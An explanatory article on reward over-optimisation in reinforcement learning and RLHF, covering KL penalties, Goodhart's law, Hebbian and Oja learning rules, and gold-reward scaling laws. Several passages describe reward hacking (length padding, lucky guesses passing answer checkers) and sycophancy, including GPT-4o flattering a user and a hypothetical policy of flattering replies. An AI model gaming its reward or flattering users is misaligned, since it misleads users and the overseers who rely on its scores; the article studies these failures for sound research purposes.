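# Reward over-optimisation and runaway reinforcement: why training on one signal diverges, and how saturation, clipping and normalisation bound it

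## What a reward signal is and how training reinforces it

Reward over-optimisation occurs when training keeps raising a measured score although the result the designers wanted has stopped improving or is getting worse. Runaway reinforcement is a related feedback loop in which each reinforcement makes the next one stronger or more likely. Both failures occur in reinforcement learning, where a system produces an output, receives a number for it, and shifts towards outputs that earn higher numbers. Engineers try to contain them by cutting the score off at a fixed limit (clipping), passing it through a curve that flattens (saturation), rescaling it by its own mean and spread (normalisation), or penalising the model for moving far from where it started.

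Much of the current work concerns language models. There the *policy* is the model being trained, which assigns a probability π(y | x) to each possible completion y of a prompt x. The *reward* is a single number r(x, y) for that completion. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second network that predicts which outputs people prefer produces this number. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program computes it, for instance by comparing the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution. In both cases the number is a *proxy reward*, a stand-in for the intended goal, which nobody can compute directly.

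### One update

The usual training method is the policy gradient. The model writes a completion, the scorer returns a reward, and the optimiser adjusts the model's weights a little. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, builds the whole family of algorithms on one product, which looks like this with the step size written in:

Δθ = α · A · ∇θ log π(y | x)

Here θ is the weights and α is the step size. The last factor is the direction to move the weights to make completion y more likely. The factor A is the *advantage*, which is how much better y scored than expected. The update makes y more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

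Suppose a model has only two possible answers to a prompt, a long one and a short one. It keeps a raw score for each, and both scores start at zero, so each answer has probability 0.5. The long answer gets a reward of 1 and the short one 0, so the expected reward is 0.5. If the model produces the long answer, the advantage is 0.5. With a step size of 1, the update raises the long answer's raw score by 0.25 and lowers the short answer's by 0.25, which increases the long answer's probability from 0.50 to 0.62. If the model had produced the short answer instead, its advantage of −0.5 would have caused the same shift.

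If the two rewards were 101 and 100, an update on raw rewards would push the model strongly towards whichever answer it happened to produce. Subtracting a baseline, such as the expected reward, removes much of this noise. The average update stays the same as long as the baseline does not depend on the chosen answer.

One cheap way to get the expectation is to sample several completions for the same prompt and compare each with the mean of the others. If four completions score 1, 1, 0 and 0, each successful one has an expected score of 1/3 and an advantage of 2/3. The other way is to train a *critic*, a network that predicts future reward. Critics matter most in tasks with many steps, where an action may pay off only later. The quantity a critic predicts is the discounted sum of the rewards still to come:

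G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its value, and a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 10. At γ = 1, the same sum grows without limit. The advantage of one step is r + γV(new) − V(old), where r is the reward received and V(old) and V(new) are the critic's predictions for the situations before and after the step. Lambert explains that RLHF usually sets γ to 1 because it treats the completion as a whole and a completion ends. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm used in much early RLHF, combines a critic with a limit on how far each update moves the policy.

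### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

People often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a very good one. So developers sample two completions for a prompt, ask a person to choose, and repeat this many times. They then fit a *reward model* to the choices. It is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. The link between its scores and human choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

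P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. It gives a probability of 0.50 at a score difference of 0, 0.88 at 2 and 0.98 at 4. Raising the difference from 0 to 2 therefore adds 38 percentage points, raising it from 2 to 4 adds 10, and any further increase adds less than 2.

Fitting minimises −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over the comparisons. This loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2, and 0.02 when it leads by 4. Lambert points out that only differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to every score leaves each predicted preference unchanged. A reward of 7 therefore means nothing by itself, and developers often shift the scores to average zero.

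The data are also noisy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites two early RLHF projects by other teams, in which labellers agreed on 68% and 72% of comparisons. A reward model can hardly record human preference exactly when people disagree that often.

### The pull back towards the starting model

A reward model is reliable only on text resembling the text that people compared. For this reason, and to keep the outputs varied, the standard recipe penalises the policy for drifting from the *reference model*, the model from which training starts. The measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

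KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

Suppose the reference model gives a long answer and a short answer a probability of 0.5 each, and the policy has moved to 0.9 for the long answer and 0.1 for the short one. The KL divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats, using natural logarithms. KL divergence is not a true distance because it depends on the order of the models, and swapping them here gives 0.51 nats. Real language models can produce too many possible texts to sum over, so engineers sample texts from the policy, compute each text's log-probability under both models, and average the differences.

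OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses the divergence from the reference model to measure how much optimisation has taken place. For example, if someone draws from the reference model until an output falls in some chosen set, the divergence is the negative natural logarithm of that set's probability. If such outputs turn up once in a hundred draws, the divergence is 4.6 nats, and if they turn up once in a thousand, it is 6.9.

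The standard objective puts reward and drift together:

maximise: expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The coefficient β sets how heavily drift is penalised. In the two-answer example, with a reward of 1 for the long answer, 0 for the short one and β = 1, the trade-off is as follows.

| Probability of the long answer | Expected reward | KL (nats) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
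| 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

The best policy is the one at 0.73, and a formula gives it directly:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Each output's new probability is its probability under the reference model multiplied by exp(reward/β), then divided by Z so that the new probabilities add up to 1. Here the long answer gets 0.5 × 2.72 and the short one 0.5 × 1, which become 0.73 and 0.27 after dividing by Z. With β = 10, the long answer's probability would rise only to 0.52, and with β = 0.1 it would rise to more than 0.9999. An output with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward.

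*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof that π* is the single best policy. For any policy π, the objective equals β log Z minus β times the divergence of π from π*. The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), physicists know the expression for π* as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, control theorists derived it for their own problems in the 2000s, and language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. Korbak and colleagues interpret it as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

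*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the two usual reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from settling on a single high-scoring answer. However, Lambert's *Lecture 10* lists 2026 recipes for tool-using models that leave it out, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3. In tests for another such recipe, TMax, Lambert and co-workers found that a small penalty made collapse less severe but also lowered the reward, and they set β to zero.

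### Goodhart's law and three ways to fail

The solution contains the proxy reward and the reference model but not the intended goal. The arithmetic above favours the long answer even if readers need the short one.

The general form of this problem is Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces this wording to a 1996 work by Hoskin.

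Over-optimisation is the same effect in training. The proxy reward keeps rising after the intended goal has stopped improving or started to get worse. Some definitions are narrower. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the term only for the stretch of training in which a higher proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward. The wider definition is more useful to someone running a training job, because a plateau in the intended goal is already a reason to stop.

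*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains why training can improve real quality at first and later reduce it. Early on, high scores and real quality coincide. Strong optimisation then moves the policy towards kinds of output that the reward model saw few examples of, where the score depends on surface features that used to accompany quality. Length is a typical example. Thorough answers tend to be long, so a reward model may come to score length itself, and a policy trained on it may first add detail and then padding.

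An over-optimised model gets better at earning the proxy reward, even on new prompts, but the proxy was never quite the right thing to measure. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. Gao and colleagues instead count overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, with the score on a finite sample as the proxy.

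Lambert considers verifiable rewards, which come from a programmed checker, much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models. Wang and colleagues object that such checks are narrow, because a sound derivation and a lucky guess with invented working receive the same reward. The two positions are compatible, because an exact check on the answer leaves little room for error about the answer but does not score the reasoning.

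Reinforcement can also go wrong in ways other than over-optimisation. A system's numbers can grow without limit, or a policy can *collapse*, putting nearly all its probability on one output or one kind of output. Each of these three failures can occur without the others.

A reward model's scores can keep growing even when it already ranks every training pair correctly. Its loss is 0.02 when the chosen answers score 4 points higher than the rejected ones and 0.0003 when they score 8 points higher, but it never reaches zero, so further training can always lower it by widening the gaps. The ranking stays correct as the scores grow, and this can happen before there is a policy.

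A policy can collapse even if its reward captures human preferences perfectly. Korbak and colleagues show that, without a KL penalty, the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the best-scoring output, or divides it among outputs that tie for best. For example, a collapsed model might answer every request for a poem with the same excellent poem.

Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, come close to this case in practice. They trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on 8,000 problems with checked answers and tracked entropy, here the model's average uncertainty about its next token. One method, GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero within the first quarter of training. The resulting models still solved 61.0% and 71.0% of MATH500, a set of maths problems, compared with 77.2% for the best method at the larger size. Each method was run only once, so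 the gap between methods is imprecise, but near-zero entropy did not destroy the ability that the reward stood for. It may still do harm that single-attempt tests miss. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites findings that training on checked answers can leave a model unable to reach some correct solutions even as its single-attempt accuracy rises, so it recommends also testing with many attempts per problem.

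In another run by Yu and colleagues, which used a method called Clip-Cov, the larger model's accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% in 400 steps. Its completions ran on to the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required box dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. Answers outside the box earned no reward, so the reward fell along with accuracy. An engineer watching the reward would have noticed this failure but could miss over-optimisation, where the reward can keep rising while performance on the real goal gets worse.

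A proxy reward can diverge from the goal even while its values stay small and the outputs stay varied. For example, a policy whose reward is capped at 1 might spread its probability over thousands of different flattering replies, all useless to anyone who wanted an honest opinion. Lambert recounts a real case of such flattery in which OpenAI's GPT-4o, after an update in April 2025, praised a user who reported feeling like both a god and a prophet.

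The failures can occur separately, but one can also cause another, as the formula for π* shows. Reward appears in it only as r/β, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. If reward scores grow during training while β stays fixed, the penalty weakens relative to the reward, and the best policy moves closer to collapse on whatever the proxy scores highest.

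## Finding the feedback loop: why reinforcing one signal without limit diverges

Whether a learner's numbers grow without limit depends on how the size of each update changes as they grow. The simplest case comes from neuroscience and involves no reward. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that a connection between two nerve cells strengthens when the first cell repeatedly helps make the second fire. The stronger connection then makes the second cell fire more readily, which strengthens the connection again.

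### Hebb's rule

Take one input x, one connection of weight w, and an output y = wx. Hebb's rule adds the product of input and output, multiplied by a learning rate η:

w ← w + ηxy = w(1 + ηx²)

The weight is a factor in the output, so each update is proportional to the weight it changes. If the input averages zero and has variance σ², the expected weight grows by a factor of 1 + ησ² per step. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a variance of 2, the factor is 1.2, and after 50 steps the expected weight is about 9,100 times its starting value. A lower learning rate only delays this growth, which takes about 460 steps at a rate of 0.01.

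With several inputs, w becomes a vector of weights, and the average update is ηCw, where the covariance matrix C records how the inputs vary together. The component of w along each eigenvector of C grows at its own rate, which depends on how much the inputs vary in that direction (the eigenvalue). If the eigenvalues are 2 and 1, the two components grow by factors of 1.2 and 1.1 per step. After 50 steps the first has grown 9,100-fold and the second only 117-fold, so weights that started evenly split now point almost entirely along the first. Hebb's rule usefully turns the weights toward the direction in which the inputs vary most, but it also makes them grow exponentially.

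### Oja's rule

An obvious remedy is to divide the weight vector by its own length, or norm, after every step. In 1982 the Finnish computer scientist Erkki Oja showed that a decay term does nearly the same job. Start with weights of length one and take a Hebbian step. The new squared length is

‖w + ηyx‖² = 1 + 2ηy(w·x) + η²y²‖x‖² ≈ 1 + 2ηy²

because w·x is the output y, and the last term is negligible when η is small. Dividing by the length therefore amounts to multiplying by about 1 − ηy². Multiplying out and again dropping terms in η² gives Oja's rule:

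w ← w + ηy(x − yw)

The Hebbian part, ηyx, is still there. The new part, −ηy²w, pulls every weight towards zero in proportion to its size. The squared length now changes at each step by about

Δ‖w‖² ≈ 2ηy²(1 − ‖w‖²)

This is positive when the length is below one and negative when it is above one, so the length settles at one. In the one-input example, the average update moves a weight of 0.5 up to 0.575 and a weight of 1.5 down to 1.125, and leaves a weight of 1 unchanged. The decay can overshoot if the weights are far too large. A weight of 4 in the same example would jump to −8 and then to 93.

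Rădulescu and Adams (2018) analyse the averaged form of Oja's rule in *Hebbian Crosstalk and Input Segregation*. If C has a single largest eigenvalue, the only stable resting points are the corresponding eigenvector and its negative. Oja's rule thus finds the same direction as Hebb's rule, but the length of the settled weights does not depend on the number of updates.

A learning rule can keep the weights bounded and still push them in the wrong direction. Brito and Gerstner (2021), in *Correlation-invariant synaptic plasticity*, simulated a neuron with three groups of inputs. One group carried a meaningful signal that was mostly quiet with occasional peaks, another carried shared random fluctuations about 1.2 times as large, and the third carried weak background noise. A rule with Oja-style decay stayed stable but learned the random fluctuations, because they had the largest variance. Rădulescu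 and Adams found that the direction can also go wrong when part of each update leaks to a neighbouring connection. In one of their two-input cases, the weights stay finite, but once about 29% of the update leaks, the learned pattern switches abruptly from setting the inputs against each other to adding them together.

The decay term can also help in networks that learn from errors. *Oja's plasticity rule overcomes challenges of training neural networks under biological constraints* (Shervani-Tabar, Mirhoseini and Rosenbaum, 2025) adds it to ordinary gradient training on 5,000 images of handwritten digits, one image at a time. The term slightly lowered accuracy in a five-layer network but raised it markedly in a ten-layer one, where it kept signals at a similar size from layer to layer instead of letting them shrink.

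### Sliding thresholds and synaptic scaling

Models of the nervous system limit reinforcement in other ways. In the model of Bienenstock, Cooper and Munro (BCM), an active connection strengthens when the receiving neuron fires above a threshold θ and weakens when it fires below it. In a common version, the update is ηxy(y − θ), and the threshold is the square of the neuron's recent average firing rate divided by a target rate. With a target of 5 spikes per second, a neuron averaging 5 has a threshold of 5, and its connections stay as they are. If its average rises to 10, the threshold rises to 20, so firing at 10 now weakens the active connections. The average has to be squared because, if the threshold equalled the average, any steady firing rate would equal its own threshold and nothing would return it to the target.

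Synaptic scaling multiplies all of a neuron's incoming weights by the same factor, for instance 0.78. Zenke and Gerstner (2017), in *Hebbian plasticity requires compensatory processes on multiple timescales*, describe the classic experiment, in which cultured neurons that normally fire about 5 times a second returned to that rate through this scaling within 24 hours of a chemical disturbance. According to *Homeostatic role of heterosynaptic plasticity*, weights scale up after hours or days of blocked activity and scale down after prolonged overactivity. Because scaling keeps the ratios between weights the same, it corrects the size of the weight vector while preserving its direction, as Oja's rule does.

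### The dispute over speed

Unlike Oja's decay, which responds to the current output, the sliding threshold responds to an average that lags behind. *The temporal paradox of Hebbian learning and homeostatic plasticity* (Zenke, Gerstner and Ganguli, 2017) illustrates the danger of this lag with a rod balanced on a moving cart. When the controller averages its readings over 10 milliseconds, the rod stays upright. At 200 milliseconds it swings back and forth, and at 300 it falls.

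The argument that the brain faces the same problem goes back to Zenke, Hennequin and Gerstner (2013), in *Synaptic Plasticity in Neural Networks Needs Homeostasis with a Fast Rate Detector*. They simulated 25,000 neurons with a Hebbian rule fitted to laboratory data and a corrective mechanism resembling the sliding threshold. They varied the mechanism's averaging time in one-second steps and ran each network for up to 24 hours of simulated time. Stability broke down sharply when the averaging time exceeded a critical value, on the order of seconds to minutes. Experiments had found that correction in living tissue takes hours or days.

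Zenke, Gerstner and Ganguli also tested synaptic scaling. Their simulated neurons measured their firing rates over 10 seconds but took an hour to rescale their weights, and activity grew out of control within 10 to 20 seconds of the start of learning. They suggested that experiments on brain slices may overestimate how fast Hebbian learning happens in a living brain, or that the brain may have additional, faster stabilising mechanisms. Zenke and Gerstner favour the second explanation. They concede that any published critical time could be wrong by a factor of 5 or 10, which would extend a two-minute limit to at most 20 minutes, but they think a factor of 100 is unlikely.

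Several replies question what this implies for real brains. *Time-course and mechanisms of homeostatic plasticity in layers 2/3 and 5* notes that the slow process it measured was scaling up after activity had dropped. Preventing a runaway requires scaling down. Inhibition from neighbouring cells might also limit activity until a slower process takes effect.

In *Dendrites help mitigate the plasticity-stability dilemma*, Wilmes and Clopath (2023) object that the models let connections change all the time, whereas the brain regulates when and where they change. Activity in their simulated network stayed stable with a corrective time constant of 10 seconds, but not with one of 30 seconds. Lowering the learning rate or increasing inhibition kept the network stable with slower correction, but it then learned less. Allowing more change only in the dendrites, the branches that receive most of a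 neuron's inputs, was less destabilising than allowing it near the cell body.

A third option is to make the slow stabilising process stronger as the weights grow. The model in *Principles underlying the input-dependent formation and organization of memories* combines Hebbian growth over minutes with scaling over hours. Its scaling term is proportional to the square of the weight, and firing rates have a ceiling. The Hebbian term therefore stops growing while the scaling term continues to grow. Scaling eventually offsets Hebbian growth, even though it acts more slowly.

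Each of these replies slows Hebbian plasticity, limits it, or adds a faster stabilising process, so none relies on measured scaling alone. The original argument still holds in the narrower form that measured scaling alone is not enough, although it rests on simulations. In *The dialectic of Hebb and homeostasis*, Turrigiano (2017) still counts the timescales of Hebbian and homeostatic plasticity among the field's deep puzzles.

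Fast correction can also cause problems. Zenke and Gerstner calculate that a correction with a 2-second timescale and a single target rate would let half-second signals through but suppress any lasting more than about 5 seconds. In their simulations, a fast sliding threshold also erased what a neuron had learned. They propose correcting the rate only when it leaves an allowed range. They also warn against relying on limits for individual connections, because if each weight may rise by 50%, all of them may rise together and the total input can still become pathological.

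### Three brakes compared in simulated robots

*Hebbian Attractor Networks for Robot Locomotion* (Dittrich, van Diggelen and Floreano, 2026) compares several ways to limit weight growth on the same task. An evolutionary search first selects the coefficients of a Hebbian rule, which then changes the network's weights while the robot moves. Maximum normalisation divides all the weights in a layer by the largest absolute weight after each update, so every weight stays between −1 and 1. The scores below are averages over 16 runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

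| Simulated robot | No normalisation | Maximum normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 359.5 ± 0.6 | 363.6 ± 0.2 |
| Hopper | 2,466 ± 382 | 3,713 ± 323 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,370 ± 602 | 6,385 ± 602 |
| Walker2D | 3,033 ± 127 | 4,533 ± 831 |

On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the team also tried clipping each weight update at thresholds of 1, 2, 5, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. A threshold of 5 preserved learning, but no threshold matched maximum normalisation. Low thresholds removed too much of the learning signal, and high ones let the weights diverge. Clipping limits how much a weight changes in each update but not how large it can grow, so at a threshold of 5 a weight can still move by 1,000 in 200 updates.

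Oja's rule, tested at rates of 0.005, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, kept the weights bounded, but some became large and the weights never settled. A likely reason is that the robots' Hebbian rule has a constant term, which changes a weight even when the receiving neuron is silent. Oja's decay is proportional to the square of that neuron's activity, so it almost vanishes then. Oja derived the decay for an update that is just the product of input and output, so it won't necessarily balance a different update.

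Maximum normalisation did not always make the weights settle either. Weights that changed at every control step usually cycled in time with the robot's gait, and freezing them mid-run left the robot unable to move. Only 21.4% of the tested networks settled at 20 updates per second without averaging, compared with 99.9% at one update per second. Averaging the neurons' activity over 20 steps raised the share at the faster rate to 92.9%. Monitoring only the largest weight would not have revealed these differences.

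### Why a policy's scores grow more slowly

Reinforcing a choice in a language model works differently because the policy turns raw scores into probabilities. Return to the two-answer policy, with a reward of 1 for the long answer and 0 for the short one. Let z be the logit, the difference between the two raw scores, and let p = σ(z) be the probability of the long answer. The policy-gradient update then changes the logit on average by

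Δz = 2αp(1 − p)

The factor p appears because the policy must produce an answer before that answer can be reinforced, which creates a feedback loop. The factor 1 − p weakens the loop as the choice approaches certainty. For large z, 1 − p is close to e^(−z), so the logit grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of updates. The table compares the policy's logit, using a step size of 1, with the Hebbian weight from the first example, which starts at 1 and grows by 1.2 per step.

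| Updates | Hebbian weight | Policy logit | Probability of the long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.876 |
| 50 | 9,100 | 4.5 | 0.989 |
| 500 | 4 × 10³⁹ | 6.9 | 0.999 |

The logit grows without limit, and the practical danger is collapse. At a logit of only 6.9, the probability of the short answer is already down to one in a thousand. The logit will not grow large enough to overflow on any computer.

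Collapse can also be sudden. If the long answer starts at a probability of 0.01, it takes about 108 updates to reach 0.99, but only about 13 of those to rise from 0.1 to 0.9. Someone who inspects samples every 50 updates could find that long answers are rare at one check and dominant at the next.

### Diagnosing a training loop

As in these cases, we can ask of any training loop whether the signal depends on the learner's own state, whether the push shrinks as that state grows, and, if it doesn't shrink, what cancels the push.

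| Loop | Dependence on the learner's state | Push as the state grows | What cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebb's rule | The output contains the weight | Grows in proportion | Nothing |
| Oja's rule | The output contains the weight | Net push reaches zero at length one | Decay term |
| Sliding threshold | The output contains the weight | Reverses once the average catches up | Higher threshold |
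| Policy with a fixed reward | The policy chooses what to sample | Shrinks with 1 − p | Nothing, but growth is logarithmic |
| Reward model on fixed comparisons | Human choices do not change | Shrinks as the score gap widens | Nothing, but growth is slow |

For a policy, the KL penalty can cancel the reward's otherwise unopposed push on the logit z. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability and the long answer earns reward r, the average push becomes proportional to p(1 − p)(r − βz), which is zero at z = r/β. When r = β = 1, the logit settles at 1, which gives the long answer the probability of 0.73 found earlier for the best policy.

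Other training methods remove one of these safeguards. A critic learns partly from its own predictions, so one overestimate can lead to another. When a model is rewarded for agreeing with its own majority answer, the reward depends on what the model already tends to produce. When training pushes down the log-probability of unwanted text, the update approaches a constant size as the text becomes rarer, instead of shrinking, so the logit keeps falling at a steady rate.

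## Measuring over-optimisation and setting a budget

The proxy reward cannot reveal over-optimisation by itself, so detecting it requires a second score that is not used in training. Human ratings could provide this score, but tracing a whole curve takes a very large number of them. Researchers therefore often use a large reward model instead and treat its score, the gold reward, as the ground truth.

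### The gold-reward method

An experiment of this kind has four steps:

1. Sample pairs of answers from the starting policy and have the gold model mark the better answer in each pair.
2. Train smaller reward models, the proxies, on those marks.
3. Optimise a policy against one proxy.
4. Score the policy's outputs with both models as it moves away from the reference model, and plot the two curves.

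Any gap between the curves comes from the proxy's errors, because the gold model defines what counts as right.

That definition is also the method's main weakness, since the gold model is itself only a model of what people want. In one example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton asked a model what is full of holes but still holds water, and kept whichever answer the proxy scored highest. The winner out of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The winner out of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. The winner out of 30,000 was a description of a pothole, with a gold reward of 0.55. The gold model scored the pothole higher than the correct answer, so it counts as an improvement in the experiment. Gao and colleagues say their main limitation is that they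 measure the gap between proxy and gold, but not the gap between gold and what people want.

### The KL divergence of best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling picks the highest-scoring of n answers. It doesn't change the model's weights, but it changes the probability of each answer, so the distribution of picked answers has a KL divergence from the reference model.

To find it, line up all possible answers by proxy reward and let u, between 0 and 1, be an answer's position in the line. Ordinary draws spread evenly over u. The best of n draws has density nuⁿ⁻¹, which piles up near 1. The divergence is the average of log(nuⁿ⁻¹) under that density, which works out as

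KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 nats for n = 60,000, so sixty times as much sampling adds only about 4 nats.

The formula is only an upper bound, although many papers treat it as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves this and gives a counterexample in which a model has two equally likely answers. Choosing the better answer every time gives a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, and best-of-n cannot exceed that however large n is. At n = 10 the formula already gives 1.40. The formula is nearly exact when n² times the probability of the most likely answer is far below 1, so that the same answer rarely turns up twice. Long free-form replies usually meet this condition, unlike answers to yes-or-no questions.

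*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the bound to other measures of divergence. Swapping the order of the two models changes the bound greatly, to n − 1 − log n, which is about 992 nats at n = 1,000.

### How the gold reward rises and falls

Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters and proxy models ranging from 3 million to 3 billion. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, always marking the answer it scored higher as the preferred one, and the researchers held back a tenth of these for validation. They optimised the main policy, which had 1.2 billion parameters, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning with PPO. They shifted and scaled the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero and the gold reward had a variance of one.

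They measured distance as d, the square root of the KL divergence, and fitted one formula to each method:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

R is the gain in gold reward. The coefficient a sets its initial rise, and b sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Both coefficients depend on the method and the proxy.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and it accurately predicted the new results when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula is less certain. It implies an infinitely steep rise at d = 0, so they doubt that it holds for very small distances, but the alternatives they tried extrapolated worse.

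Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b) and its height is a²/(4b). The gain returns to zero at d = a/b, which is twice the distance of the peak and four times its KL divergence.

For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b·log d − b. Setting it to zero gives

d = e^(a/b − 1), with a gain of b·d at that point

The gain returns to zero at d = e^(a/b), which is about 2.7 times the distance at the peak and 7.4 times the KL divergence there. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.79 when d = 4.48 (a KL divergence of about 20 nats) and returns to zero at d = 12.2.

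| KL (nats) | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.52 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.71 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 40 | 6.3 | 1.66 |
| 80 | 8.9 | 1.11 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.00 |

The curve is nearly flat around its peak. Stopping at half the optimal KL divergence loses 5% of the peak gain, and continuing to double the optimum loses 8%, whatever the values of a and b. The best-of-n curve falls faster on either side of its peak, with losses of 9% and 17%, so on both curves stopping at half the optimum loses less than continuing to double.

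However, the position of the peak is very sensitive to the proxy. The reinforcement-learning peak is at 20 nats when b is 0.4, about 7 nats when b is 0.5, and about 106 nats when b is 0.3. A KL budget copied from a project with a different reward model could therefore be badly wrong.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies did better in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and the coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size. For reinforcement learning, the same value of the coefficient *a* fitted every proxy, and only *b* fell as the proxies grew. More comparisons also helped, although proxies of every size learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000. Training on four times as many comparisons raised the gold reward substantially, but making four passes over the same comparisons did not raise it.

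Policy size made little difference to over-optimisation. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less than the smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold. Lambert lists bigger policies among the remedies for over-optimisation, arguing that they can raise the reward while moving less. The experiment only partly supports this, because the larger policy moved less per training step but could not safely move any further overall. Only two sizes were tested, so a trend could easily have gone unnoticed.

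Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same result. Some changes to a policy add divergence without affecting either reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. A budget in nats therefore applies only to the method it was measured for. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy reward, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

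For a given divergence from the starting model, runs with a KL penalty had a higher proxy reward than runs without one, but no higher gold reward. The penalty made the policy settle sooner, so it gave no more protection than stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

They also offer an explanation for the shape of the curves. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent random error. Choosing outputs with a high proxy reward then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky errors. If both follow normal distributions centred on zero,

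expected gold reward = proxy reward × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error))

When the two variances are equal, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of gold reward. The gold reward falls short of the proxy but never declines, so ordinary noise cannot explain the downturn, although heavy-tailed errors can behave differently. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the downturn to the policy producing kinds of text that were missing from the proxy's training data.

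If that is right, collecting comparisons of the policy's new outputs should help. Under the fitted formula, splitting a run into k equal stages and retraining the reward model between them adds b·d·log k to the final gain. In the worked example, four stages would raise the gain from 1.79 to 4.28. That figure is too optimistic to rely on, because it assumes that a and b stay constant and uses the formula at short distances, where it is least reliable.

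### How large a budget the data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias supply one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Their model treats alignment as choosing from a large collection of responses. Each response has an independent gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a random fraction p of the responses suitable. The starting policy chooses among these without any information about reward, so it earns μ on average. The trained policy may use the comparisons, and its gain can be no larger than

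σ√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The proof bounds the gain in two separate ways.

Under the starting policy, the reward of the chosen response is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If the KL budget lets a policy move K nats from the starting policy, a standard inequality shows that its average reward can rise by at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

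The second half concerns the data, where M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The data doesn't distinguish between the remaining responses, so choosing one of them gives μ on average. At best, the policy finds the top response among those 2pM, and the highest of that many normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2·log(1 + 2pM)) on average. Both limits hold for any method of fitting the proxy.

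In practice, the KL budget should grow like log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one pushes the policy further than the comparisons can support. With σ = 1, p = 0.01 and 100,000 comparisons, the useful budget is about 7.6 nats and the gain is at most 3.9. With a million comparisons, the budget is 9.9 nats and the maximum gain is 4.5, so ten times the labelling justifies only 2.3 more nats. Nobody can measure p directly in a real project, so the rule is better for adjusting a budget that already works than for choosing the first one.

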